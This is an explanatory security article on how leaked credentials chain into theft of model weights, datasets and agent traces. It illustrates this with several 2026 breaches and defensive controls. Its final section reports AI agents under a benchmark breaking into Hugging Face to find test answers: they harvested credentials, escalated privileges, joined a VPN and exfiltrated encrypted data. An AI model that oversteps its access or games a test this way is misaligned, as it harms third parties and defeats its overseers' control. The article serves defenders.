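# From leaked credentials to stolen models and training data: how the attacks connect and how to stop them

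## Credentials, model weights and training data

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights and the model's design can run the model. To produce the weights, a company needs training data (text, images, code, records of earlier conversations), a lot of computing power, and staff with access to both. Staff and their programs use credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let a person or program into a system. Credentials leak when, for example, an engineer publishes a script that still contains a key, or a program writes a token to a log. A stranger who finds the key or token can then use it just as its owner would.

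An intruder's gains from a leaked credential depend on which systems it gives access to and what people have stored there. Sometimes they have stored another credential, which gives access to another system. An attack chain is a sequence of steps in which each step gives the intruder what the next one needs. The research organisation RAND (2024) used this idea in its study of how attackers might steal model weights. When its experts rated 38 attack methods, they counted an attack as successful if it brought the intruder closer to the weights, even if other attacks were needed to complete the theft.

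### What a credential does

A service that receives a request must first authenticate the caller, which means establishing who it is, and then check whether that caller may do what it asks. The second check depends on the credential's scope, the set of actions and data that it permits. A request can fail either check. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a web standard for granting programs access, specifies one error for a token that is expired, revoked or malformed, and a different one for a valid token whose scope is too small. A defender can therefore stop a thief by revoking the stolen credential or by having limited its scope beforehand.

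Under the bearer token standard, anyone who has a bearer token can use it in every way that any other holder can, with no further proof of identity. The token does not show the service whether its holder is the owner or a thief. Many of the tokens that machine-learning teams handle every day are bearer tokens.

An access key from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has an identifier and a secret, and a program uses the secret to sign its requests instead of sending it. This protects the secret in transit, but a thief who has both the identifier and the secret can sign requests too. AWS offers long-term keys, which never expire, and temporary ones, which stop working at a set time. A company can also attach a role (a named set of permissions) to a machine, which then receives temporary credentials automatically, so nobody has to store a long-term key. This is a form of workload identity, in which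 a program proves what it is to get a short-lived credential.

The role determines which machine can obtain the credential, but a copy will usually work on other machines until it expires, unless the company has restricted where requests may come from.

A service can restrict a key to certain network addresses. It can also require the caller to prove possession of a second, cryptographic key. *OAuth 2.0 Proof-of-Possession (PoP) Security Architecture* (Hunt, Richer and colleagues, 2015), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes this second check for when bearer tokens give too little protection. A thief who copies a token protected this way from a log can't use it without the second key. If that key is in the same log, the thief has both, so the method works best when the second key never leaves the machine.

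### One model and its keys

In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson, who simulate attacks on companies for IBM, divide the life of a model into five phases. These are design (which for them means collecting and cleaning data), building, testing, deployment and management. At an invented company that trains a coding assistant, staff use a different credential in nearly every phase.

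Engineers keep the data-collection scripts in a code repository, which they and their automated jobs can read and change with a source-code token. GitHub describes its older "classic" tokens as less secure than its fine-grained ones. But according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, some features still work only with classic tokens, so teams have a reason to keep using them. The scripts also need a cloud storage key to save the data they collect.

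The training job reads the data from that storage and periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, commonly to the same storage. A late checkpoint is nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished model. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data among its routes of attack, and forgotten checkpoints fit that description. The job also reports its progress to an experiment tracker, a service such as Weights & Biases that records settings, error curves and often samples of the data. It authenticates to the tracker with an experiment-tracker key.

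When the model is ready, staff upload it to a registry, a catalogue of model versions. Many companies use Hugging Face's hub, which hosts both models and datasets, and access it with a model-hub token. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three roles. A read token gives access to every repository its owner can read, including the private repositories of any organisation the owner belongs to. A write token also allows changes to repositories the owner can edit. A fine-grained token covers only the resources its owner selects. A read token that a junior employee created for a short experiment may therefore give access to every private model the company has.

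The company then serves the model from its own machines, and customers use an inference API key to send it prompts through a programming interface. If the company has configured access correctly, this key lets them get the model's answers but none of its files. The service also logs prompts and answers. If the assistant works as an agent, the logs include agent traces, which record what the agent read, wrote and ran in a session. These logs often end up in cloud storage, so the storage key that the collection scripts used in the first stage may also give access to the logs in this last stage.

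Separate keys help only if their scopes are separate too. Companies can run every phase on a single platform, and Hawkins and Thompson demonstrated what an intruder with stolen credentials could do on three such platforms: Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google's Vertex AI. On each, one data scientist's or engineer's access was enough to copy out models or datasets. The team began with valid credentials, so the demonstrations show what the platforms permit but don't measure how often criminals do it.

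### Four kinds of loss

Weight theft means copying the files that store a model's weights. RAND argues for guarding weights above all else because they are the product of expensive training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Once a thief has the weights, they need only the model's design, which they might work out from the structure of the weights, and computing power to run it, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring, and the owner cannot revoke the copy as they could a leaked key, which takes minutes to replace.

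Query-based extraction means reconstructing part of a model, or imitating the model, from its answers alone. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, cites work in which researchers recovered the internal width and one layer of commercial language models by querying them. It also cites a proof that exact extraction is impossible and that even building a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive in general. Imitation through distillation is less demanding, because a developer trains one model on the outputs of another and needs only similar behaviour.

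Dataset theft is the copying of stored training data, prompts or agent traces. Hawkins and Thompson suggest that a thief may want to avoid the expense of assembling the data, exploit personal or medical details in it, or threaten to publish it. RAND points out that developers scrape or buy much of their training data, so they have little exclusive control over it. The sensitive data is therefore what others can't scrape or buy, such as customers' prompts and the traces of agents working in private code.

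Training-data extraction recovers training examples from the trained model, without access to the dataset. It works because models can memorise particular examples and reproduce them. NIST reports that certain models reveal information such as email addresses at rates above 8%, and that attackers who already know more can extract more. The same models may attach an address to the wrong person, which makes extraction a poor substitute for the dataset, but it can still expose people whose addresses come out correctly. A weaker attack, membership inference, only establishes whether a given record was in the training data. This can still be harmful if the data came from patients with a rare disease, because it can reveal that a person has the disease.

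Sources in this field use the same terms for different attacks. NIST uses "model extraction" for attacks that query the model. Hawkins and Thompson use it for downloading the model's files with a stolen login, which is weight theft, and they call dataset theft "data extraction." A company that claims protection against model extraction may have capped the number of queries per customer but done nothing about downloads. Anyone assessing such a claim should ask which credential the attacker is assumed to hold.

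Stealing one asset can also help an attacker get another. An intruder with stolen weights can query the model privately, for as long as they like, to look for memorised training data. With stolen logs of prompts and answers, an attacker can distil the model without querying it.

| Credential | Weight theft | Query-based extraction | Dataset theft | Training-data extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
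| Source-code token | Through keys in the code | Through keys in the code | Through keys in the code, or data files beside it | Through keys in the code |
| Cloud storage key | Yes, from checkpoints | Only from logged answers | Yes | After weight theft |
| Experiment-tracker key | If the tracker stores checkpoints | Only from logged answers | Yes, for recorded data | After weight theft |
| Model-hub token | Yes | If the hub also runs the model | Yes | By query, or after weight theft |
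| Inference API key | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The table assumes that each credential has its ordinary scope, but real credentials often allow more. Some providers let an inference key list the files that a customer has uploaded, in which case the bottom row understates the risk. A Hugging Face token can be used both to download private models and to run paid queries. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes both risks that the table gives for an inference key that can only run queries, which are leaks about the training data and extraction of the model.

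Evidence from real leaks supports the hub and tracker rows. In November 2025, Wiz's *Exposure Report* described a Hugging Face token, left in a deleted copy of a code repository, that gave access to about 1,000 private models at one leading AI company. Wiz also found that employees had leaked several Weights & Biases keys, which exposed the training data of many private models. Wiz, a security firm that sells protection against such leaks, did not name the company, so outsiders cannot check the count. It reported what the leaked credentials gave access to, but did not report any theft.

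Stolen credentials also do damage outside these columns. LLMjacking is the use of stolen credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense, and the thief may have no interest in the model's secrets. A token with write access also allows tampering. When the security start-up Lasso found leaked Hugging Face tokens in 2023, it warned of both theft of private models and poisoned training data. SecurityWeek's *Major Organizations Using ‘Hugging Face’ AI Tools Put at Risk* reports that Hugging Face responded by retiring one type of token in a way that essentially ended its write access. The tokens could still read files, which is enough to steal weights.

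### Why a chain can loop

The source-code row of the table has many indirect entries because people leave keys in repositories, as they do in many other places. An entry in MITRE's catalogue, reproduced in insidejob's *Unsecured Credentials*, describes intruders who search a compromised system for plaintext files, command histories, environment variables and private keys. The entry marks the technique as one that attackers have used against real AI systems. Jones and Hardt warned in 2012 against putting tokens in web addresses because servers often log the addresses.

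Machine-learning data can also contain credentials. Hawkins and Thompson note that a coding assistant's training data may include them, because people leave keys in the code that the assistant learns from. They also cite a researcher at the security firm Trend Micro who found plain-text credentials in the storage of some Azure Machine Learning workspaces. Agent traces are even riskier, because if an agent opens a configuration file to fix a bug, any key in that file goes into the trace.

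An intruder can use a credential to search the stores it opens, find another credential there, and repeat the process. The 2026 breaches at Fireworks, which hosts models for other companies, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, are a real case to check for this pattern. A credential's reach is everything it opens, directly or through further credentials found on the way. Let S(c) be the set of stores that credential c opens, and K(s) the set of working credentials in store s. The reach of c starts as S(c). Each round adds S(k) for every credential k in K(s), for every store s already in the set, until a round adds nothing new.

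Suppose a token opens one repository. The repository contains a key to ten storage folders, and a log in one of those folders contains a hub token for 200 private models. The first token has a scope of one store but a reach of 211. An administrator can look up the scope on a settings page, but not the reach, which depends on what is inside the files and can grow when somebody saves a new log. Removing the hub token from that log cuts the 200 models from the reach of every credential that leads to them only through that log.

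An attack on the coding-assistant company could take four steps. First, an engineer copies a notebook into a personal public repository, forgetting that it contains a read token for the model hub, and a stranger finds the token. The company could have stopped the attack here by scanning its employees' public repositories as well as its own, and revoking the token before the stranger tried it.

Next the stranger uses the token to download a private dataset of agent traces from the hub. The engineer had never needed those traces for the notebook, but had permission to read them, and the token gave the same access. The hub would have refused the download if the engineer had used a fine-grained token limited to the model that the notebook needed.

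The stranger searches the traces and finds a cloud storage key that an agent printed months earlier while debugging a failed upload. This step fails if the company removes credentials from traces before storing them, or if the agent was using temporary credentials, which would have expired by then.

Finally, the attacker uses the storage key to copy the checkpoints of an unreleased model. The company could prevent this by restricting the key to the upload folder or by accepting requests only from its own network. Without either control, it has to rely on the files being too large to copy quickly. RAND expects the weights of the most advanced models to take up terabytes, so an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a system in a given time, could slow the copying enough for someone to notice. But under the same limit, the attacker could copy a model of a few gigabytes in an afternoon.

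## The Fireworks and Cursor breaches of 2026

In October 2026 an attacker used a sequence much like this one against Cursor. The attacker used a key that Cursor had issued to its supplier Fireworks AI to copy agent traces, then used credentials found in the traces to get into other systems. However, the attack ended in tampered software, and Cursor has not reported losing any model weights. Fireworks itself suffered two intrusions that month, and Notion and Uber also lost data.

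Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own notices, which the security engineer David (2026) combined into one timeline in *Fireworks AI Breach*. Each company can examine its own systems but has to rely on the others' accounts of theirs. The notices are therefore more reliable on what happened inside each company than on how the attack passed from one company to the next.

### Two intrusions at Fireworks

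On 6 October Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to David, the intruder had used them to read environment variables in a limited number of customer accounts. An environment variable is a setting that a computer passes to a program when it starts, and teams often use one to supply a key without writing it into the code. The programs in this case were evaluation jobs, which score a model's answers. An evaluation job may need a key if, for example, it uses another company's model to do the grading. According to Fireworks's documentation, the platform supplies all the secrets customers create there to their evaluator as environment variables.

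So customers had put the keys where Fireworks told them to. A customer could have kept every key out of its own code and logs and still have had working keys in the store that the intruder read. Fireworks' internal credentials gave access to its customers' other suppliers, and neither Fireworks nor any single customer could have worked out the full extent of that access.

In its first bulletin, on 9 October, Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the prompts and answers that pass through a running model). On 9 November, it reported that the intruder had reached datasets and models. In an early notice like the first bulletin, "no evidence" describes only what the investigation has found so far.

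The other intrusion came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day an intruder used the provider to reach the machines and run an unauthorised workload. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes Fireworks as saying that this "led to additional customer data impact". None of the published accounts explains what the workload did. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, adds that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. That figure comes from one unnamed person, so it deserves less weight than the dates.

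RAND's warning about less secure copies seems to apply to the October 24 intrusion. The intruder reached customer data through development machines, without having to break into the systems that serve customers.

*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the fullest list of what Fireworks lost. The intruder got descriptive details of customers' resources, such as names, identifiers and creation dates, and billing records including addresses, invoices, balances and usage. For a small number of customers, the intruder also got secrets, pieces of datasets and some model weights. Payment card numbers were safe because Fireworks does not store them.

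Fireworks found no impact on its Inference, Training SDK and Nexus products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). This is plausible because, according to 杨, these products keep no customer data by default, so an intruder who arrived in October would have found no earlier prompts to copy. That protection doesn't extend to files that customers upload for training or batch inference. Fireworks temporarily closed self-service uploads and downloads of these datasets, which suggests that it saw the stored files as the weak point.

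杨 also reports that Fireworks revoked and replaced the affected credentials and service accounts (accounts that programs use), removed unneeded permissions, and blocked the intruder from creating new credentials. Otherwise, an intruder with enough permission could create a new key and keep working after the company revoked the stolen one. Fireworks also narrowed its network paths, tightened access to storage, improved its logs and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment. It detected the October 24 intrusion on the same day and has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since October 25.

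Fireworks has not said how the attackers first got its internal credentials. An employee may have left one in a public file, malware may have taken one from a laptop, or an insider may have sold one. Fireworks links the early October incident to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, a practice known as LLMjacking. Reports disagree on whether it blames the same group for the later breach. Greig treats both as part of one string of attacks, while Claims Journal says Fireworks gave no information about who was responsible for the later one.

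### What "incomplete models" means

Only Fireworks has reported a loss of model weights in these breaches, and secondary accounts describe it differently. According to the November 9 update quoted in Claims Journal, the investigation found an impact on "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Bot Mutiny lists the same three things. David writes of incomplete model weights, and 杨 uses a Chinese phrase for unfinished ones. The quotation is the best guide to Fireworks' wording, but "incomplete" could mean either partial or unfinished.

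Whether a stolen model is unfinished or partial matters a good deal to its owner. An unfinished model is still in training, but its weights already form a complete, working model. If training was nearly over, the thief has something close to the final product. A partial model is missing some of its files, perhaps because somebody interrupted the copying, and usually won't run without them.

Another possibility is that the customer stored only their changes to an open model. Fireworks specialises in these models, which anyone can download, and a customer who adapts one may not store a complete copy. A thief can combine the changes with the public model to get the customer's full version. It is unclear from the published accounts which of these Fireworks meant, so a customer who received a notice would need to ask.

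It is also unclear whether the weights left Fireworks' systems. David says that the attacker "reached" them, and Claims Journal says that the breach "impacted" them. Either word could describe access without copying, which would not be weight theft. Both accounts connect the models to the early October incident, but Greig mentions datasets and other AI-related data only after describing the October 24 intrusion, so some of the loss may have occurred then.

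In these breaches, the compromise of a provider exposed some customers' model weights. The intruder probably reached them by misusing credentials, since Fireworks found the affected models while investigating that misuse. Nobody outside the company knows whether those credentials had leaked to where a stranger could find them or were taken by an intruder already inside, so the breaches don't establish that a leaked credential caused the loss of weights. No company has described a case in which a customer's exposed key led someone to a set of weights.

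### From Cursor's traces to a tampered extension

Cursor shared data with Fireworks through a storage bucket, a container for files in a cloud service, and gave Fireworks a read-only access key to it. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November 2026, says that Fireworks exposed the key and that an attacker used it to copy data from the bucket.

The bucket contained coding agent traces, mostly from 2025. They came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, a setting that stops Cursor from training on their work, so Cursor was permitted to use them for training. A small number of the traces contained unredacted credentials. Removing these credentials before sharing the traces would have stopped the attack at this point.

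In the autumn of 2026, the attacker used the credentials to get into online workplace tools at Cursor, so at least some of them still worked. If the working ones were in traces from 2025, they had been valid for nine months or more. The company does not explain why credentials from users' coding sessions gave access to its own tools. Its engineers presumably use Cursor themselves, so some of the traces may have been theirs, but this is a guess.

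The attacker used the workplace tools to reach archived source code repositories that Cursor did not use in production, some of which included business contacts. The attacker also reached a limited amount of customer support data and email, product usage figures, contact details, and summaries of some conversations with the coding agent. Some users had sent credentials to the support team, and the attacker got those too. Those credentials may have given access to systems at other companies, which would extend the attack beyond what Cursor could observe.

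This internal data included a credential for the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace. The cache stores copies of extensions (add-ons for a code editor) for users to download. On 29 October the attacker placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension there. Cursor takes its extensions from a public registry called Open VSX, but users received the cached copies, so the attacker didn't have to compromise the registry or Anthropic.

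The altered copies had the genuine extension's identifier, so users had no reason to suspect them. The exposure lasted from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, a little over 11 hours, according to Cursor's first notice, quoted in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). The malware tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the user's computer. Errors in its code and extensions' normal lack of administrator rights limited this on most Windows and Mac machines. Uninstalling the extension does not remove the access, and the security firm Sophos advised affected organisations to replace any credentials accessible from those machines.

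Cursor gave Fireworks a key that could only read one bucket. The attacker could not use it to alter the traces stored there, but the traces contained credentials that the read-only setting did not restrict. Starting from those credentials, the attacker could reach Cursor's support records, old source code and a store of software that developers install. The last credential in the sequence had write access.

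Cursor gives its figures as shares or upper limits:

- Fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed.
- Fewer than 0.05% of users had coding agent traces exposed, all of them people who were not using Privacy Mode.
- At most 5,000 users may have received the altered extension. These are the people who requested particular cached versions that day.

Cursor did not publish the totals behind the percentages, so outsiders can't turn them into counts. For every million users, 0.05% would be 500 people. The percentages show what share of customers need to act, but they are a poor measure of how serious the breach was, because the attacker needed very few working credentials to get from the traces to the marketplace.

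Cursor says the attacker did not reach customers' code repositories, live prompts and answers, the production systems that run Cursor, or the prompts and code of people in Privacy Mode. It also says that its app and official updates were safe, because it ships them from a separate code hosting system that the attacker never entered, and that the attacker did not get any signing keys, which let a company mark software as its own. Keeping the hosting systems separate probably prevented a much worse breach, since a tampered app update could have gone to every user. Cursor does not list model weights as either unaffected or lost.

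Cursor detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, then deactivated Fireworks' key and began to revoke and replace other credentials. Cursor does not say when it detected the intrusion, but it describes these steps before the tampering of October 29. If events happened in that order, the attacker still had a working credential for the cache after the clean-up had begun. Cursor blocked the attacker's last known attempt on November 1.

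Cursor later replaced every exposed credential it had found, starting with the riskiest, and then all the others in use across its internal systems. It moved its inference traffic away from Fireworks and ended Fireworks' access to all shared datasets. Where its suppliers allowed it, Cursor limited which networks a credential would work from. It also checked every other extension, rebuilt the marketplace and redeployed its production systems. It added secret scanning to all its code repositories and extended scanning to other internal data. This suggests it had not been scanning all its repositories before, but it doesn't show where the attacker found the credential for the cache.

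The company emailed customers' team administrators a list of the keys to replace and asked the services that had issued those keys to revoke them. Asking the issuers was sensible because a customer may take days to act on an email.

### Uber and Notion

Uber had built a cloud environment for a vendor. On 7 October someone used the vendor's valid credentials to read driver's licence records there, and Uber's alerts did not go off, according to David. Because the credentials were valid, an alert would have had to depend on something else, such as where the requests came from or how much data they copied.

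Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026) reports that Uber, in its California notice, blamed compromised credentials at a service provider. According to Bot Mutiny, the news site TechCrunch identified the provider as Fireworks. The dates are consistent with this, since Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials on October 6 and Uber heard from its provider on October 9, the day of Fireworks' first bulletin.

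If the provider was Fireworks, the attacker read Uber's records a day after Fireworks found the problem and began containing it. Fireworks could lock the intruder out of its own systems, but any key the intruder had already copied would keep working at Uber until Uber blocked it. Uber cut its data connections on the day it was warned, two days after the attacker read the records. The investigation established on October 13 that someone had used the credentials to access Uber's data, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026).

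The known number of victims rose quickly as Uber filed notices with more states. Bot Mutiny reported about 7,870 people in three states on November 13. A few days later, Slashdot's *Uber Says Hackers Stole Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (2026) relayed a TechCrunch report that close to 150,000 drivers were affected, and *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) put the figure at more than 149,000. These people had never dealt with Fireworks, and their data was unrelated to any model.

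Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had sent its data to Fireworks instead of giving Fireworks access to read it. It used Fireworks to run open models and to classify conversations for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says that the breach affected fewer than 1% of its workspaces and exposed transcripts of chats with Notion's AI. For the vast majority of those workspaces, the transcripts were not labeled with the user or workspace, although users could have identified themselves in what they typed.

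The transcripts also left out the results of tool calls, such as the contents of a configuration file an agent had opened, so they were probably less useful to an intruder than Cursor's traces. They could still contain keys that users had pasted in, and Notion told affected customers to replace any such keys. It has not reported any further intrusion that started from the transcripts.

Fireworks told Notion about the breach in stages. On November 2 it said that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks by the next morning and on November 4 deleted everything it had stored there. The deletion came after both intrusions, so it could only protect the data from later ones. On November 6 Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and on November 8 it confirmed which data was. Notion contacted the affected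 customers on November 9, more than two weeks after the second intrusion.

### How firm each link is

The table covers each link in order. "Stated" means the company concerned has said so publicly, whether or not anyone else has confirmed it.

| Link | Status | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone obtains Fireworks' internal credentials | Stated by Fireworks | How it happened |
| Internal credentials open customers' stored secrets | Stated by Fireworks | Which customers |
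| Internal credentials open incomplete models | Inferred from Fireworks' findings | The route, and whether anyone copied the models |
| The cloud provider's incident opens development machines and customer data | Stated by Fireworks | What the workload did |
| Fireworks exposes the key to Cursor's bucket | Stated by Cursor | Which intrusion, if either, exposed it |
| Traces yield credentials for workplace tools | Stated by Cursor | Whose credentials they were |
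| Workplace tools open old repositories and support data | Stated by Cursor | Dates |
| Internal data yields a credential for the extension cache | Stated by Cursor | Where the credential was |
| A provider's credentials open Uber's licence records | Stated by Uber | Confirmation from Uber that the provider was Fireworks |
| Fireworks' breach exposes Notion's transcripts | Stated by Notion | Which intrusion exposed them |
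| One attacker is behind all of this | Unknown | Any statement to that effect |

David makes the point in the last row that no public statement confirms a single intrusion behind the losses at Uber, Cursor and Notion. The companies shared a supplier and the losses came close together, but a criminal group may also have sold what it took to others.

For a defender, the most important unknown is which incident exposed Cursor's key. It may well have been the one in early October, when the intruder was reading keys that customers had stored with Fireworks. But a key to a bucket of training data could just as well have been on a development machine, where the October 24 intruder would have found it. Cursor does not say when the attacker copied the traces.

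If the earlier date is right, the attacker had about three weeks before the tampering of October 29, and Cursor could have stopped the attack by replacing every key it had given Fireworks as soon as the first bulletin came out. If the later date is right, the attacker needed only five days, and replacing the key on October 9 would not have helped if Cursor had then given Fireworks the new key.

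## Judging the evidence for such chains

Cursor described nearly every step of the attack it suffered, from the copied traces to the tampered extension, but few victims publish that much. Most accounts of a leaked credential establish only one or two steps, and readers tend to assume the rest. The five-grade scale below shows how much the evidence in a case establishes.

| Grade | What somebody has established | Typical evidence |
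|---|---|---|
| Exposed | A stranger could get the credential | The credential itself, in a public file or a thief's archive |
| Tested | Researchers showed that it worked and what it opened | A list of the files or models behind it |
| Used | An intruder got in with it | Access logs, or a bill for work that nobody ordered |
| Copied | The intruder took data or a model | Download records, or the data turning up elsewhere |
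| Exploited | Somebody put the copied material to use | A sale, or a login with a credential found in the data |

An intruder can use a credential that no researcher has seen, so a case can reach "used" without passing through "tested". The grades also measure evidence rather than harm, so the hub token that Wiz reported in 2025 stays at "tested" even though a thief could have done enormous damage with the private models it gave access to.

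A stolen credential and whatever it opens need separate grades. If a thief copies a key from a laptop, the key is graded "copied", but the storage it opens stays "exposed" until somebody shows that the thief accessed it. Many exaggerated reports come from giving the storage the same grade as the key.

### From "tested" to "copied"

Microsoft's exposure of 38 terabytes of data in 2023 is an older case that reached only "tested". Its AI researchers had published a link for downloading some open models, and the storage token in the link gave access to the whole storage account. Wiz, which found the token, reported that the account held backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords and keys. Those passwords might have opened other Microsoft systems, but ethical researchers don't try passwords they find. Wiz could therefore establish what the token opened, but not which other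 systems an attacker could have entered using the passwords. It did not report that anyone else had used the token.

Such a case can easily be retold as a theft of 38 terabytes, partly because the people who find a leaked key can check what it opens but can't see who else has used it. Only the owner and the service that issued the key have logs of its use. They may not have recorded every read, and they may not want to publish what they did record. Words like "exposed", "leaked" and "breach" are also used both for data left accessible and for data that was stolen. Security firms and headline writers gain from the more alarming reading, and a thief with data to sell has the strongest reason to exaggerate.

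Victims have an incentive to understate how much was stolen. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying in the reviewed logs doesn't mean that no data was taken. To rule out copying, a company needs records of every read for the whole time the credential worked. Without them, it should say that it doesn't know whether data was copied.

### LiteLLM and Mercor

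LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets software call more than 100 language models in one format, so a machine that runs it is likely to store keys for several AI providers. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its automated build. According to BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* (2026), this gave the group the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the public catalogue of Python packages. The group then uploaded two versions containing malware that collected cloud keys, login keys and AI keys from the machines that installed them.

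LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the two versions were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March before PyPI blocked them. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and its components, were not affected because the bundle fixes the version of each component. Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* adds that LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the bad versions by 16:00 UTC that day. Deleting a package does not protect keys that the malware has already sent out, and many of those keys appeared online five months later.

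TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* is headlined as a leak of data belonging to some of the world's biggest organisations, but the article describes stolen credentials. The security firm CloudSEK counted more than 2,500 affected organisations and 434,000 automated build pipelines. Hudson Rock, another security firm, released a 153-gigabyte archive after examining a 195-terabyte file. Both firms offer tools to check whether a company is in the leak, which also bring them potential customers. The pipeline count is surprisingly high for a package available for 40 minutes, and it may include machines that the tampered scanner infected directly.

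The victims' credentials therefore count as "copied", and most of the systems behind them count as "exposed". A few count as "tested", at least in the narrow sense that the researcher Kevin Beaumont found their keys still worked. TechRadar reports that the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced the keys.

Mercor is the victim with the most direct connection to AI training. It recruits contractors and supplies training data to AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor itself confirmed that the incident was part of the LiteLLM compromise. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) called Mercor the first organisation to publicly acknowledge being hit by the campaign.

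What the intruders took is much less certain. A different criminal group, Lapsus$, claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code, and BeyondMachines reports that the group listed it for auction. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* puts the claim at hundreds of gigabytes. Mercor's spokesperson told The Record that the company had moved promptly to contain the incident, but did not immediately answer questions about the claim. It is also unclear how Lapsus$ would have got data from an attack by TeamPCP, though one group may have sold access to the other.

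Several reports presented this as an established loss of training secrets. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) carried a headline that Mercor "confirms major data breach". The OECD's AI-generated summary, *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), states as fact that the attack exposed AI training information. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) is more careful in places, and says the attack exposed "what may be" the industry's most closely guarded secrets.

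Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), citing *Wired*, and The Next Web reports investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic and a class action. These responses don't prove what was taken, since a customer will pause work on a suspicion and people can sue before anyone has established what was in the stolen files. Mercor is probably at "used". An auction listing would put it at "exploited" if the data are genuine, but the sellers' word is the only evidence of that in these reports.

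### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face and copied private data, and both companies published detailed accounts. OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must find and exploit software flaws, and the agents inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions.

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and passed them to other agents, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in how Hugging Face's servers read such files. A server returned its environment variables, which included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. The agents got inside through this flaw. The leaked user credentials may have saved them little more than signing up, because anyone can open a Hugging Face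 account.

After that, the agents followed the loop of using credentials to get more credentials. Another flaw let them run commands on 41 servers, where they collected the machines' temporary credentials. They then took credentials for several cloud accounts, the code repositories, the staff messaging system and the VPN, which connects outside machines to the company's private network. With the VPN credentials they connected a machine of their choosing to that network, which got them past controls that protected the code repositories from outsiders. Accepting a key only from the company's own network is a good control, but it doesn't stop a thief who can join the network.

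The agents gained administrator-level access to one cluster of servers and created a highly privileged program in another. OpenAI's report also establishes that the agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and a 731-megabyte private file belonging to CyberGym, an earlier benchmark from the same researchers. They also took a 16-megabyte CyberGym archive, encrypted it, and uploaded it in five parts to a public dataset.

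According to a summary that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the two benchmarks. The only customer records the agents read were technical details of search queries. Hugging Face reports no effect on other customers' models or datasets, and it checked its published software and found it clean.

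That puts Hugging Face's credentials at "exploited" and its code and the benchmark data at "copied". It is less clear whether the agents got any use out of the data. OpenAI (2026) wrote in July that the models had chained flaws to obtain test solutions, while Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) says that the agents failed to achieve their original objective.

There is no report that the agents copied private model weights, although they got deep into the systems of a company that stores a great many of them. This is only weak evidence that the weights were well protected, because the agents were looking for the answers to a test and had no reason to take weights. A human thief with the same access might have taken them.

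Some controls held. Intelliway describes a database that refused the agents' connection because it accepted only listed callers, and a policy that blocked a malicious script in the build system. The agents altered one private code repository, but OpenAI says the change never reached the production software. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions Hugging Face reconstructed did not advance the attack. An automated attacker can tolerate that failure rate because a failed attempt uses very few resources.

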